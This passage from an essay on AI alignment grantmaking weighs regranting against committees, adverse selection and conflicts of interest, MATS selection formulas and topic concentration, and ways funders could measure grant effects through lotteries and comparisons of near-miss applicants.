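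This arrangement suits someone with rent to pay, but it could make direct grantors more conventional. A grantor who wants to keep a full budget would do best to fund people whom the other evaluators already like. Funders could weaken that pressure by rewarding unusual grants that succeeded, but it takes much longer to find out whether a grant succeeded than whether the next round approved it.

Regrantors can also respond to very small and urgent needs. Ryan Kidd gave $500 for emergency travel to a conference and $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo. If a committee had spent two hours discussing either request, the staff time might have cost more than the grant.

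### Do individuals choose bolder projects?

Evidence from science funding suggests that individual discretion changes what gets funded. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2018) studied ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research. Outside experts score its proposals, but programme directors choose which to fund and need not follow the scores. The directors tended to favour proposals that the experts disagreed about, especially if at least one expert rated them highly. Many of these proposals would have ranked lower by average score.

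This shows that directors chose differently, but it doesn't establish that their choices were better. Wang's study of rejected AI conference papers is evidence against their approach, because papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer later collected fewer citations than those with the highest average scores. But citations may undervalue the rare project that matters enormously, which is what ARPA-E's directors were looking for. The directors were also full-time specialists whose awards often ran to millions of dollars, whereas a regrantor with a day job may spend half an hour on a $5,000 proposal.

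Some of Manifund's larger grants were unusual choices. Three regrantors gave $80,000 in total to research on acausal interactions, a theory of how agents might coordinate without being in contact. Five of the eight largest projects were from groups that do not appear among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. Some of these groups may never have applied, so this doesn't prove that the fund would have turned them down. Both funders supported the other three (Forethought, LessWrong's parent company and the makers of AI Digest).

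### Why the last funder to look may choose badly

When a project needs only one yes, adding funders makes it more likely to get money, whether or not it is good. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are good, and every funder approves 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A single funder backs 12 good projects and 8 bad ones. If five funders judge the projects independently and one approval is enough, about 20 good projects and 33 bad ones get money, so most of the funded projects are bad.

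The fifth funder does much worse if it considers only projects the other four have rejected. On average, about half a good project and 52 bad ones remain. Even if it is as skilled as the others, this funder would back roughly 17 bad projects for every good one. Economists call this adverse selection. A lone funder may believe it has found a neglected opportunity when the others had good reason to reject it.

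The numbers are invented, and real funders' mistakes are not independent. If four funders all turn someone down because they listen to the same adviser, their rejections are weaker evidence than four separate judgements. Funders also reject projects for reasons unrelated to quality. The head of the Long-Term Future Fund found it legally awkward to make grants to individuals through the charity that housed the fund, so a regrantor could sensibly fund an individual whom that charity had avoided.

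Nanda used this reasoning when giving $60,000 to the fellowship for bloggers. The fellowship had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem", and Nanda saw no adverse selection in funding it. Gavin Leech, another regrantor, gave $5,000 to Apart Research, which trains new researchers, despite noting that several similar groups also struggled to get institutional funding. Regrantors need to know why other funders said no before trusting their own enthusiasm, but the applicant may not know the reason or may not want to share it.

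A committee is more likely to include somebody who knows about a problem missing from the application, such as a complaint about how the applicant treated colleagues. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked what had gone wrong in 2022, when a foundation funded by the crypto exchange FTX gave many people regranting budgets. Young thought a similar period might be starting. Austin Chen, a Manifund regrantor, suggested an "AI safety court" to judge allegations for the whole community. No such body exists, so regrantors have to ask around about applicants.

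A sceptic's veto matters more when a bad grant could do harm than when it would only waste money. For a four-month stipend to study interpretability, the likely cost of a mistake is the stipend, so letting one enthusiast approve it seems reasonable. That seems less reasonable for a project that might speed up the development of dangerous AI, because every extra funder who can approve it alone makes the harm more likely.

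### Friends, colleagues and fees

Small-grant funders often know their applicants. Thomas Larsen consulted several trusted people before funding the acausal research. Becker described the case for Lyptus as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Asking people who know an applicant is a sensible way to assess someone with no published work, but an equally good applicant whom none of the funder's contacts have met will have no one to vouch for them.

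Li (2017) measured a similar trade-off at the NIH in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. Li treated reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited that person's research, and compared applicants close to permanent committee members with those close to temporary members, who have less influence. Reviewers were biased in favour of work in their own area, but they were also better at judging its quality. Their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt, so excluding close reviewers might have made the funding decisions worse.

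Li's result supports letting an interpretability researcher judge interpretability proposals. We can infer much less from it about friends, flatmates or former employees, because citing someone's paper is not a personal relationship. NIH committees also have many members who can challenge a biased colleague, a check that a regrantor lacks.

Some funders handle conflicts of interest by rejecting the applicant. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funded 42 of 654 applicants and rejected others for reasons that included complicated conflicts of interest. Under a strict rule, well-connected applicants can therefore lose grants they deserved. Other funders disclose the conflict and go ahead. For instance, when Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to LessWrong's parent company, Mangla mentioned having a job at an organisation that was working with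 the company.

Lightcone Commons also has conflicts of interest. Oliver Habryka runs the platform, evaluates applications on it and helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which put money into the first round. The platform normally charges 5%, of which 2% goes to evaluators, but it waived the fee for the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid the appearance of a conflict. On $2 million, the waiver would be worth about $100,000. A commenter on the fund's closure replied that a bigger issue than fees was that, in such a small field, much of the money would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people allocating it.

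An evaluator earns more when other funders give more money through that evaluator's recommendations. If evaluators directed all of a $20 million round, they would split about $400,000. This pays people for work that many have done for little money, but it also rewards them for winning funders' trust, and a confident writer might win that trust more easily than a careful one.

An applicant may also get fewer independent judgements than there are funders. Lightcone Commons' first evaluators included Habryka and Caleb Parikh from the Long-Term Future Fund, as well as Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who had evaluated the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Someone the old fund rejected might therefore face some of the same judges again. An AI crash could also leave several funders short of money at once if, as Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Tallinn and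 Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI.

Evaluators who decide separately can still favour the same group of applicants. According to *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, most of the money in an earlier round went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, the charitable movement from which many alignment funders came. Adding more evaluators from that movement would give its members more chances of being funded but do little for anyone outside it.

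An open application form helps outsiders only if someone who can fund them reads their applications. At the Long-Term Future Fund, anyone could apply at any time without an introduction, and Parikh wanted its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, to keep that policy. Lightcone Commons also accepts applications from anyone, and its staff read each one when it arrives. But no evaluator has to consider the application after that, so a newcomer without contacts still needs to interest one of them.

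## How do selection criteria affect which research directions get pursued?

Even newcomers who interest an evaluator have to propose work that the evaluator values. Over hundreds of applications, evaluators' preferences can narrow the range of research in a field. Evaluators may mark down unfamiliar ideas, applicants may expect this and propose something safer, and people whose direction gets no money may drop it or leave the field.

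A field can be narrow in its topics, methods, academic disciplines or countries, and a funder can widen one of these without widening the others. A fund might support twenty topics that all require the same kind of machine learning experiment, or people in thirty countries who all study one topic.

Small preferences can add up. Suppose 100 newcomers want to do alignment research, 50 in a familiar direction and 50 in an unfamiliar one. Before applying, ten switch to the familiar direction because they think it is easier to fund. The funder then approves 40% of familiar proposals and 30% of unfamiliar ones. Among rejected applicants, half of those in the familiar direction continue with other funding, compared with a quarter of those in the unfamiliar one. That leaves 42 people in the familiar direction and 19 in the unfamiliar one.

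| Invented figures | Familiar direction | Unfamiliar direction |
|---|---|---|
| Want to work on it | 50 | 50 |
| Apply to work on it | 60 | 40 |
| Win a grant | 24 | 12 |
| Lose but carry on | 18 | 7 |
| End up working on it | 42 | 19 |

The unfamiliar direction starts with 50% of the people and ends with 31%. If the reviewers approved 40% of applications in each direction, it would still end with only 34%. If nobody switched directions before applying, it would end with about 40%, even with the reviewers' bias. A funder that looks only at its own approval rates could therefore miss most of the decline.

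### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

The best experiment on this took place at an American medical school. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues collected 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 faculty members, who scored the proposals' likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them. The 12 winners got $2,500 each and a better chance at a share of $1 million in seed grants. Like many alignment grants, these pay for the first steps of a project.

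To measure novelty, the researchers had a librarian assign each proposal standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. They counted how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Twelve keywords make 66 possible pairs, so a proposal with 6 new pairs would score 9%. The researchers ranked the proposals by this percentage.

The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a large drop given that the average score was 5.7. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for the drop. Among the less novel ones, a bit more novelty raised the score, so reviewers seem to have liked new ideas up to a point.

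This part of the study is weaker than the rest, however, because nobody can assign novelty at random. It uses 689 scores of proposals from the medical school's own university and adjusts for the authors' publications and the proposal's subject and length. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

One study randomised how close each proposal was to the reviewer's own expertise. The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones, probably because experts notice more problems. If the same happens in alignment, it would put popular directions at a disadvantage. An interpretability proposal is likely to reach a reviewer who knows exactly how such projects fail, while a proposal on an obscure theory might get a higher score from someone who can't see its flaws.

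Li's study of the NIH found that reviewers instead favoured work close to their own. Boudreau and colleagues suggest this may be because NIH reviewers know the applicants' names and discuss proposals in committee. Alignment funders usually know the names too and often ask others about the applicants, so Li's result is probably the better guide to how these funders behave.

Evidence from records, rather than experiments, also points to a penalty for unusual work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a Swiss programme in which scientists with more novel work got lower ratings and fewer grants, and a study that found European Research Council panels selected against high-risk research. According to *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), proposals that crossed disciplines succeeded less often in Australian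 data.

Novelty and risk can have different effects, though. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined whether the NIH renewed its standard research grants in 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on four measures of risk.

| What made a grant risky | Difference in renewal rate | Relative fall |
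|---|---|---|
| Its papers disrupted earlier research | −11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Its results were extreme, good or bad | −9.5 points | 20.5% |
| The researcher had moved away from earlier work | −6.9 points | 15.2% |
| The work differed from what peers were studying | −4.0 points | 9.5% |

More novel research, by contrast, was more likely to win renewal, possibly because renewal panels judge projects that have already produced results and can see whether an unusual idea worked. A first alignment grant is more like the medical school's competition, where reviewers had only a proposal to judge. An application for a second six-month stipend is more like a renewal, so the penalty for changing topic is the more worrying finding for those applicants. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators, though their study can't establish that the risk itself caused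 the rejections.

Funders that average scores may be more cautious than researchers want them to be. Carson and colleagues asked active biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects, and they preferred ones that reviewers disagreed about. Those who knew most about a proposal's subject liked disagreement most. Taking these preferences into account would change the decision for about 10% of projects.

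### What does it cost to change someone's direction?

Many scientists say they shape their work to suit funders. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a programme that gave out money quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Some would have been more ambitious, and others would have moved to new topics or tested ideas that their colleagues thought unlikely to work. They were answering a hypothetical question, so the share who would actually change their research might be lower.

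Funders can also use money to pull people towards neglected topics, but this is expensive. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a subject and invites applications, often because it has few active grants there. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied which scientists responded. To measure how far each invitation was from a scientist's earlier papers, Myers used a formula that compares the topics in two documents:

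similarity = the sum, over shared topics, of (weight in one document × weight in the other ÷ how common the topic is)

A shared topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much. Two papers that both mention "cells" are barely related, but two that discuss the same uncommon virus probably are.

According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists mostly applied for funding when the call was close to their existing work, and the size of the budget mattered much less. Being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th.

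In the online appendix, Myers estimates that getting a scientist to shift research direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it). A scientist with a 20% chance at $400,000 has expected funding of $80,000. Quadrupling that could mean a $1.6 million grant at the same odds, or an 80% chance at the original grant. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

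One standard deviation is a small distance between projects. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, Myers's examples of a close next project include a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. A DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV is a step further away. Most people outside the field would call both the same kind of research.

Still, Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost.

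These scientists had years of specialised knowledge and labs in which one piece of equipment could cost over $100,000. A physics graduate moving into alignment has no such investment in interpretability or agent foundations, so a $35,000 grant might be enough to determine which one they learn first, although nobody seems to have measured this. After a few years of learning the tools and meeting the people, the same researcher would be much harder to redirect. If the grant does determine that first choice, its criteria could affect the researcher's work long after the money has run out.

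Changing direction later also seems to hurt the quality of the work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact the new work has. The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents, according to Nature Asia. Papers about COVID-19 had more impact than usual because the information was in demand, but those by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work still did worse than the others. People who change direction may differ from those who don't, and researchers new to a field may be cited more slowly, so part of the penalty may not reflect the quality of the research.

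### What happens to an idea after a rejection?

Scientists can drop a project even if they stay in research. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier work in which scientists abandoned between a third and a half of the lines of research that funders had turned down. A gap in funding can have a similar effect. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* argues that unpredictable money affects both how scientists plan their research and whom they can employ, and trainees in American labs left universities when a grant renewal was late.

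None of this proves that rejection narrows a field, because the mix of ideas would stay the same if people abandoned popular and unpopular ones at the same rate. Rejection narrows the field only if reviewers reject unpopular ideas more often, or if the people who have them find it harder to get money elsewhere. Unequal access to other funding seems likely in alignment, where someone turned down for an interpretability project could also try several fellowships and company teams, while someone working on an unusual theory might have nowhere else to go. But there are no figures on rejected alignment applicants by research direction.

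### How the MATS score treats distant experience

MATS's composite score for empirical applicants weights research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Before adding these up, MATS multiplies the research score by a factor based on the relevance of the applicant's experience. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* lists the factors as 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

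Suppose three applicants each get 3 out of 4 for research skills, technical execution and soft skills.

| Experience | Research part | Technical part | Soft skills part | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 × 3 × 1.0 = 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 = 1.275 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 2.775 |
| Distant | 0.50 × 3 × 0.60 = 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 2.4 |

The distant applicant can't make up the difference by being better at everything else. Perfect 4s for technical execution and soft skills would raise the composite to 2.9, still below the direct applicant's 3.0. A distant applicant with a perfect research score and 3s for the rest would score 2.7, less than the adjacent applicant with 3s throughout.

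"Distant" here means distant from the streams the person applied to. An economist who applied to a stream on markets for AI agents might count as direct, but would count as distant if the only streams available were on interpretability. The multiplier therefore favours whatever topics MATS's mentors already work on, and it gives applicants a reason to choose streams close to their past work even if they would rather do something new.

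The discount could be reasonable, given the penalty that Hill and colleagues found for researchers who moved far from their earlier work. But those researchers already had careers, while many MATS applicants are just starting theirs. A programme meant to bring people into a new field will also have many good applicants whose experience is far from it. Whether 0.60 is too harsh depends on how well such applicants do once admitted, which nobody yet knows.

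The technical execution score affects the mix of methods. Half of it is for machine learning engineering, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics, so mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite. All else being equal, a mathematician who scores 4 for mathematics, 2 for software and 1 for machine learning would have a composite about half a point lower than an engineer who scores 1, 4 and 4.

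MATS's own analysis suggests that this suits some streams better than others. It found that interpretability streams in the empirical track put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills. Streams on control and oversight, which look for ways to supervise AI systems that might be untrustworthy, gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. MATS calls the composite a compromise between these preferences and recommends showing reviewers separate scores for different kinds of stream. That might help the mathematician, but only if their application had already reached the mentors.

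The formula does not apply to the theory and policy tracks, but about three-quarters of the tenth cohort's applicants applied to the empirical track.

### Referees from inside the field

Applicants to MATS could name up to two referees. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those who didn't have one.

| Type of referee | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without one |
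|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organisation | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Academic in AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Academic in social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The written summary says that government referees counted against applicants, but the table shows the opposite. Only referees from other industries were associated with a lower chance of an applicant being ranked.

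Much of the advantage of having an AI safety referee probably comes from the experience applicants already have. Someone who knows a person at a safety organisation well enough to ask for a reference has often worked or studied there, and would have a stronger application anyway. Among empirical applicants who reached the last stage, having such a referee predicted whether mentors ranked them, with an AUC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This corresponds to the share with a safety referee being about 14 percentage points higher among applicants whom mentors ranked than among the rest.

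The composite did not include the type of referee, but mentors could read the references. MATS now recommends drawing mentors' attention to safety referees as a quick sign of whether someone is already in the field. This disadvantages newcomers from other disciplines and from places without a safety organisation. It could also count the same experience twice, because the relevance multiplier already rewards it.

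### The list of mentors sets the list of topics

Mentors influence topics more than the score does. Besides choosing their fellows, most MATS mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme shaped the fellows' projects. Some assigned a topic or gave fellows a list to choose from. A fellow can't easily work on something that no mentor knows about.

MATS saw that this gave it influence over the whole field. It estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers at the time, and it was training about 60 people per programme. After that winter, it decided to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and bring in more mentors for evaluations, oversight, control and governance.

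| Programme | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, final projects | about 20% (one branch only) | about 33% | not given |
| Winter 2023–24, fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024, planned | 35% | 17% | 27% |

MATS's 2023 figures count only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a network, so they probably overstate how fast interpretability as a whole grew. Interpretability would still have been the largest topic after the planned cut. Kidd said it also attracted the most interest from applicants and potential mentors, so the programme was not simply imposing it on them.

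A programme could recruit mentors in many new topics and still send most of its fellows to a few popular ones, because some mentors take more fellows than others. One mentor estimated that 11 of the 39 mentors (28%) for summer 2024 worked on interpretability, compared with about 8 of 23 the previous winter. But Neel Nanda alone had ten fellows that winter, about one in six of the cohort.

The range of topics has since widened. MATS mostly left out governance before 2024, but its tenth cohort had tracks for policy and strategy, technical governance, theory and computing infrastructure as well as empirical work. The range of methods may have narrowed. In late 2025 Kidd described a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. MATS accepted 27% of those who applied to be mentors for winter 2026, compared with all of them in summer 2022. Kidd said that it considers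 the diversity of research when choosing mentors. For applicants who want to work on an unusual topic, the choice of mentors, made before applications open, may therefore matter most.

### How funders influence what newcomers work on

Funders also affect the list of mentors. MATS has said that its budget depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. Including a mentor whose topic doesn't interest funders could therefore leave the programme with fewer places, even if no funder asks it to drop anyone.

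Fellows also learn to write for funders. In winter 2023–24, MATS based its research plan assignment on the Long-Term Future Fund's application form. At the start of the programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to the fund to continue their research, 30 received grants. This helped fellows who needed an income, but it also meant that a whole cohort planned its work around one funder's questions. MATS thought the fellows had concentrated more on publishable projects than the previous cohort, who had changed topics more often.

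Publishable projects tend to produce a clear result quickly. After looking round a recent poster session, a MATS mentor thought most of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor argued that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers benefit more from work that is easy to show to others. In response, the mentor chose people who would be happy to sit and think for three months. A prospective applicant with no PhD or coding experience looked for streams like this mentor's, found very few and was unsure about applying. A programme's rejection figures don't include people who decide not to apply for this reason.

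Other critics worry that the money steers people towards AI companies. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows which organisations interested them, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter who worked in AI policy argued that this resulted from MATS's choice of mentors and fellows, and pointed out that another fellowship, ERA, had decided to give two-thirds of its places to governance. Another critic blamed funders, arguing that they had favoured research that can be done inside AI companies and so skewed the applicant pool towards it before MATS chose anybody.

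Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and admitted to being biased, replied that some alignment research needs access to the most advanced models, and that several of the best interpretability teams are at these companies. If 44% of fellows study interpretability, their interest in working there is not surprising. The survey was also meant to help MATS decide whom to invite to a careers fair, so it had no questions about starting a new organisation or working independently. It can't show whether funders changed anyone's interests, because nobody surveyed the same people before they had heard of the funders.

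### Does an open call bring in different people?

A funder that doesn't rely on existing mentors might attract a wider range of ideas. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, invited proposals from researchers anywhere. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60, so about 7% of applications got funding.

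The clearest gain is a wider range of disciplines. The selected projects came from mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. In another project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. People like these might well have been rated as distant under the MATS formula unless a suitable stream already existed.

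It is harder to tell how much the call widened the range of countries. The applications came from 42 countries, but the announcement doesn't list where the 60 winners work. The three projects it describes in detail are all based in North America, though the institute picked them to show the range of subjects.

An open call's criteria could also favour familiar work. "Innovation" is one of five criteria, and a very new idea will often look weak on feasibility and actionability. But the institute helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before the final review. This help could be particularly useful to someone from another discipline who has a good idea but doesn't know what alignment reviewers expect.

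The Alignment Project is a poor model for very small grants. It had £27 million available, expert reviewers for every full proposal, and applicants with established careers, including some well-known professors. Myers's results suggest that established researchers will usually propose something close to what they already do, and the Stanford project builds on a method one of its leaders had developed. An open call may therefore broaden alignment mainly by finding researchers whose existing work is relevant, which is much cheaper than persuading researchers to start on something new.

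This funding still leaves the field open to influence from AI companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. There is no evidence that they influenced which projects won grants.

### The case for concentration

Spreading people across more topics takes mentors' time. In winter 2023–24, 95% of MATS mentors said that taking on another fellow would slow their own projects. New topics can also lack willing mentors. MATS approached seven governance researchers in summer 2023, and only one was interested. The following year it contacted 25 more and ended up with four governance mentors for the summer. If a programme reserves places for a topic without a good mentor, the fellows may learn less than they would have in a crowded topic.

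People working on the same problem can also share tools and training. Nanda gave 30 people a month of preparatory training in interpretability, with common software, reading groups and pair programming, and then chose ten for the main programme. The other 20 still learned methods that other teams use. Doing this for 30 people with 30 different topics would be hard, and they would also have fewer colleagues able to spot their mistakes.

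Some directions deserve less money. If very novel proposals are worse on average, as Boudreau and colleagues allow, then reviewers who mark them down are partly right. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer some evidence that NIH panels penalize risk too heavily. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that were cited more often in patents. But this evidence covers only the risky projects that panels accepted, and the ones they rejected may have been much worse.

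MATS argues for variety by describing its mentors as a portfolio of bets, in which some research agendas may fail and the value of adding a mentor depends on which mentors it already has. The twenty-eighth interpretability fellow could then be worth less than the first fellow on a neglected topic, even if interpretability is the better subject overall. How much less is a matter of judgement, and a funder that believes interpretability is far more promising than other approaches could reasonably choose the twenty-eighth fellow.

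Research directions with few researchers are also fragile, because one employer's change of plan can end much of the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for agent foundations, turned towards AI governance in 2024. Kidd welcomed its new work but would have liked five researchers to continue their more experimental version of agent foundations there. A few small grants might be enough to keep such a direction going.

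## How could alignment funders measure the effect of their grants?

Alignment funders already hold most of the information needed to estimate what a grant does. They know who applied, how reviewers scored each person and whom they turned down. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes, found no published comparison group for any of them, and proposed building one from these records. A funder could also create a comparison group by choosing among applicants by lot, or find one among people who applied when money ran short for reasons unrelated to them.

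Each approach needs an outcome that someone can check for both funded and rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are often visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering emails. A six-month stipend will have run out about a year before the 18-month check, so nobody would count as retained just because the original grant still funds them. People on a second grant are harder to classify, and a study should probably report them separately.

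### Following up past near misses

The cheapest study looks backwards. A funder would first write down which jobs count as AI safety, when it will check and how it will compare the groups, and post this publicly. It would then pull the score, decision and date for every application near its bar. The Long-Term Future Fund's bar rose twice within a year, so a study of its grants would have to use each applicant's distance from the bar at the time:

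distance from the bar = average score − bar on the date of the decision

Someone who doesn't know who was funded would then look up what each applicant was doing 18 months later. Before comparing retention above and below the bar, the researchers would check that the two groups had looked alike when they applied. They would also check whether scores bunch just above the bar, a sign that scores were steered, which is the main threat to this design.

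Scores can also be distorted unintentionally. One commenter on the audit, who had managed technical hiring at a large company, described a failed round in which the panel's scores hid quite different ideas of a strong candidate. Random disagreement of this kind does little harm to comparisons of applicants near the funding bar, because it makes who gets a grant depend more on chance. Differences in scoring would matter more if they were correlated with applicants' career prospects, for example if a new manager scored generously and mostly read applications on a topic with plenty of jobs.

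The Long-Term Future Fund can evidently identify its borderline applications, since it based fictionalised lists of narrow decisions on them. In 2023 it was also working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, a 2023 appeal to donors, fund managers Linch and calebp said the aim was to compare the fund's grants with Open Philanthropy's and see which kinds had achieved most. They did not mention following up rejected applicants.

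Applicants gave their details only to apply for a grant. Thomas-Walters therefore thinks that a funder who wants to use those details to study careers would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in using the data, and that it should replace names with codes and report no individual results. A tick box on the application form would let applicants in future rounds give this consent when they apply.

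### Drawing lots among applicants judged equal

A fund could run a partial lottery among the applications its reviewers can't rank against each other. It would explain this in advance on the application form and ask entrants to agree to a follow-up. It would record each entrant's job, experience and score before the draw, then follow up with everyone at 18 months and perhaps again at three years.

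The analysis has to compare everyone who won the draw with everyone who lost it, including winners who declined the money and losers who found funding elsewhere. Moving people between the groups based on what they did later would bring back the differences that the draw removed.

The main threat to the study is what losers do next. One commenter suggested giving them a certificate saying that they were selected for the lottery but lost. This would be kind, and it would preserve some of the grant's value as a signal to employers. But it might also help losers get funding elsewhere, which would narrow the gap between winners and losers that the study is trying to measure.

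The Transformative AI Fund could add a lottery for borderline applications while its process is still new. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the fund that include impact assessment, with the first due before the end of 2026. Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, previously worked at Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit known for randomised trials, but the launch announcement mentions neither a lottery nor a comparison group. The fund also accepts applications at any time, so it would have to hold borderline cases for a monthly draw, and the delay would burden applicants.

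### The grants that had to wait in 2023

In the summer of 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had just under $1 million in reserve and had been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that were above its funding bar. Linch and calebp blamed the shortage largely on the collapse of FTX, with weak technology stocks and crypto prices probably contributing. These causes were unrelated to any applicant's merits, so two people with the same score could be treated differently depending on when they applied.

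The worst of the shortage passed quickly. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching money from Open Philanthropy, and its managers no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the funding bar peaked around September and then fell back to about its early 2023 level.

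*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* studied similar delays, counting any interruption of more than 30 days in an American lab's grant. It tracked who left, and also found that affected staff who kept working in the country earned 20% less than those whose funding continued. A study of the 2023 hold could likewise examine what people lived on while they waited.

Comparing the held grants directly with those the fund paid would be misleading, because the held ones had lower scores. A better comparison uses earlier applicants with similar scores, and uses the higher-rated applicants to remove whatever else changed over those months:

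effect of the hold = (held in 2023 − similar scores earlier) − (higher scores in 2023 − higher scores earlier)

Suppose 52% of the people whose grants were put on hold stayed in alignment, compared with 64% of earlier applicants with similar scores. Suppose also that retention among higher-rated applicants fell from 78% to 74% (all figures are invented). Funders would then attribute 8 points of the 12-point difference to the hold, because retention would probably have fallen by the other 4 anyway.

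A researcher would need to know the scores, the dates each hold began and ended, and whether the fund ever paid. The outcome would be retention 18 months after the fund would normally have paid. Those 18-month periods ended in early 2025, so a researcher could collect the results now.

The main threat to this comparison is that applicants in the summer of 2023 differed from earlier ones with the same scores. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, said that the held applications included many from MATS participants who wanted to continue their research, and that these were better than usual. The fund also became stricter about interpretability grants sometime between May 2023 and March 2024. It was also trying to pass held applications to other funders, so some applicants may hardly have waited.

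The hold also affected very few people. The fund had made about 22 grants a month in the year to March 2023. At that rate, the hold would have affected about nine people a month, or 27 if it lasted three months. With 27 people in each of the four groups, a study could reliably detect only an effect of about 50 percentage points or more. The next shortage would be more useful for measuring the effect of grants if the fund drew lots to decide which grants just above its bar had to wait.

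Chance can also affect who gets funded through which manager reads an application. If two managers received similar applications and one approved more, a researcher could compare the outcomes of all the applicants each manager considered, including those rejected. But the fund often gave applications on similar topics to the same manager, so a difference in outcomes might come from the topics rather than the grants.

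### How many people would a study need?

The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people in each group:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the retention rates without and with a grant. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. To tell 60% from 70%:

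7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 = 353 people per group

Halving the difference between two groups roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so small effects require large samples. Traag and colleagues found later funding rates of 18% and 20% among applicants near the funding cutoff. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 6,030 people per group.

MATS had 63 people on the waiting list for its tenth cohort. If it compared them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers, it could reliably detect only a difference in retention of about 24 percentage points, such as 40% against 64%. If it found 60% retention on the waiting list and 70% among those with offers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +27 points, so the programme might have slightly reduced retention or greatly increased it.

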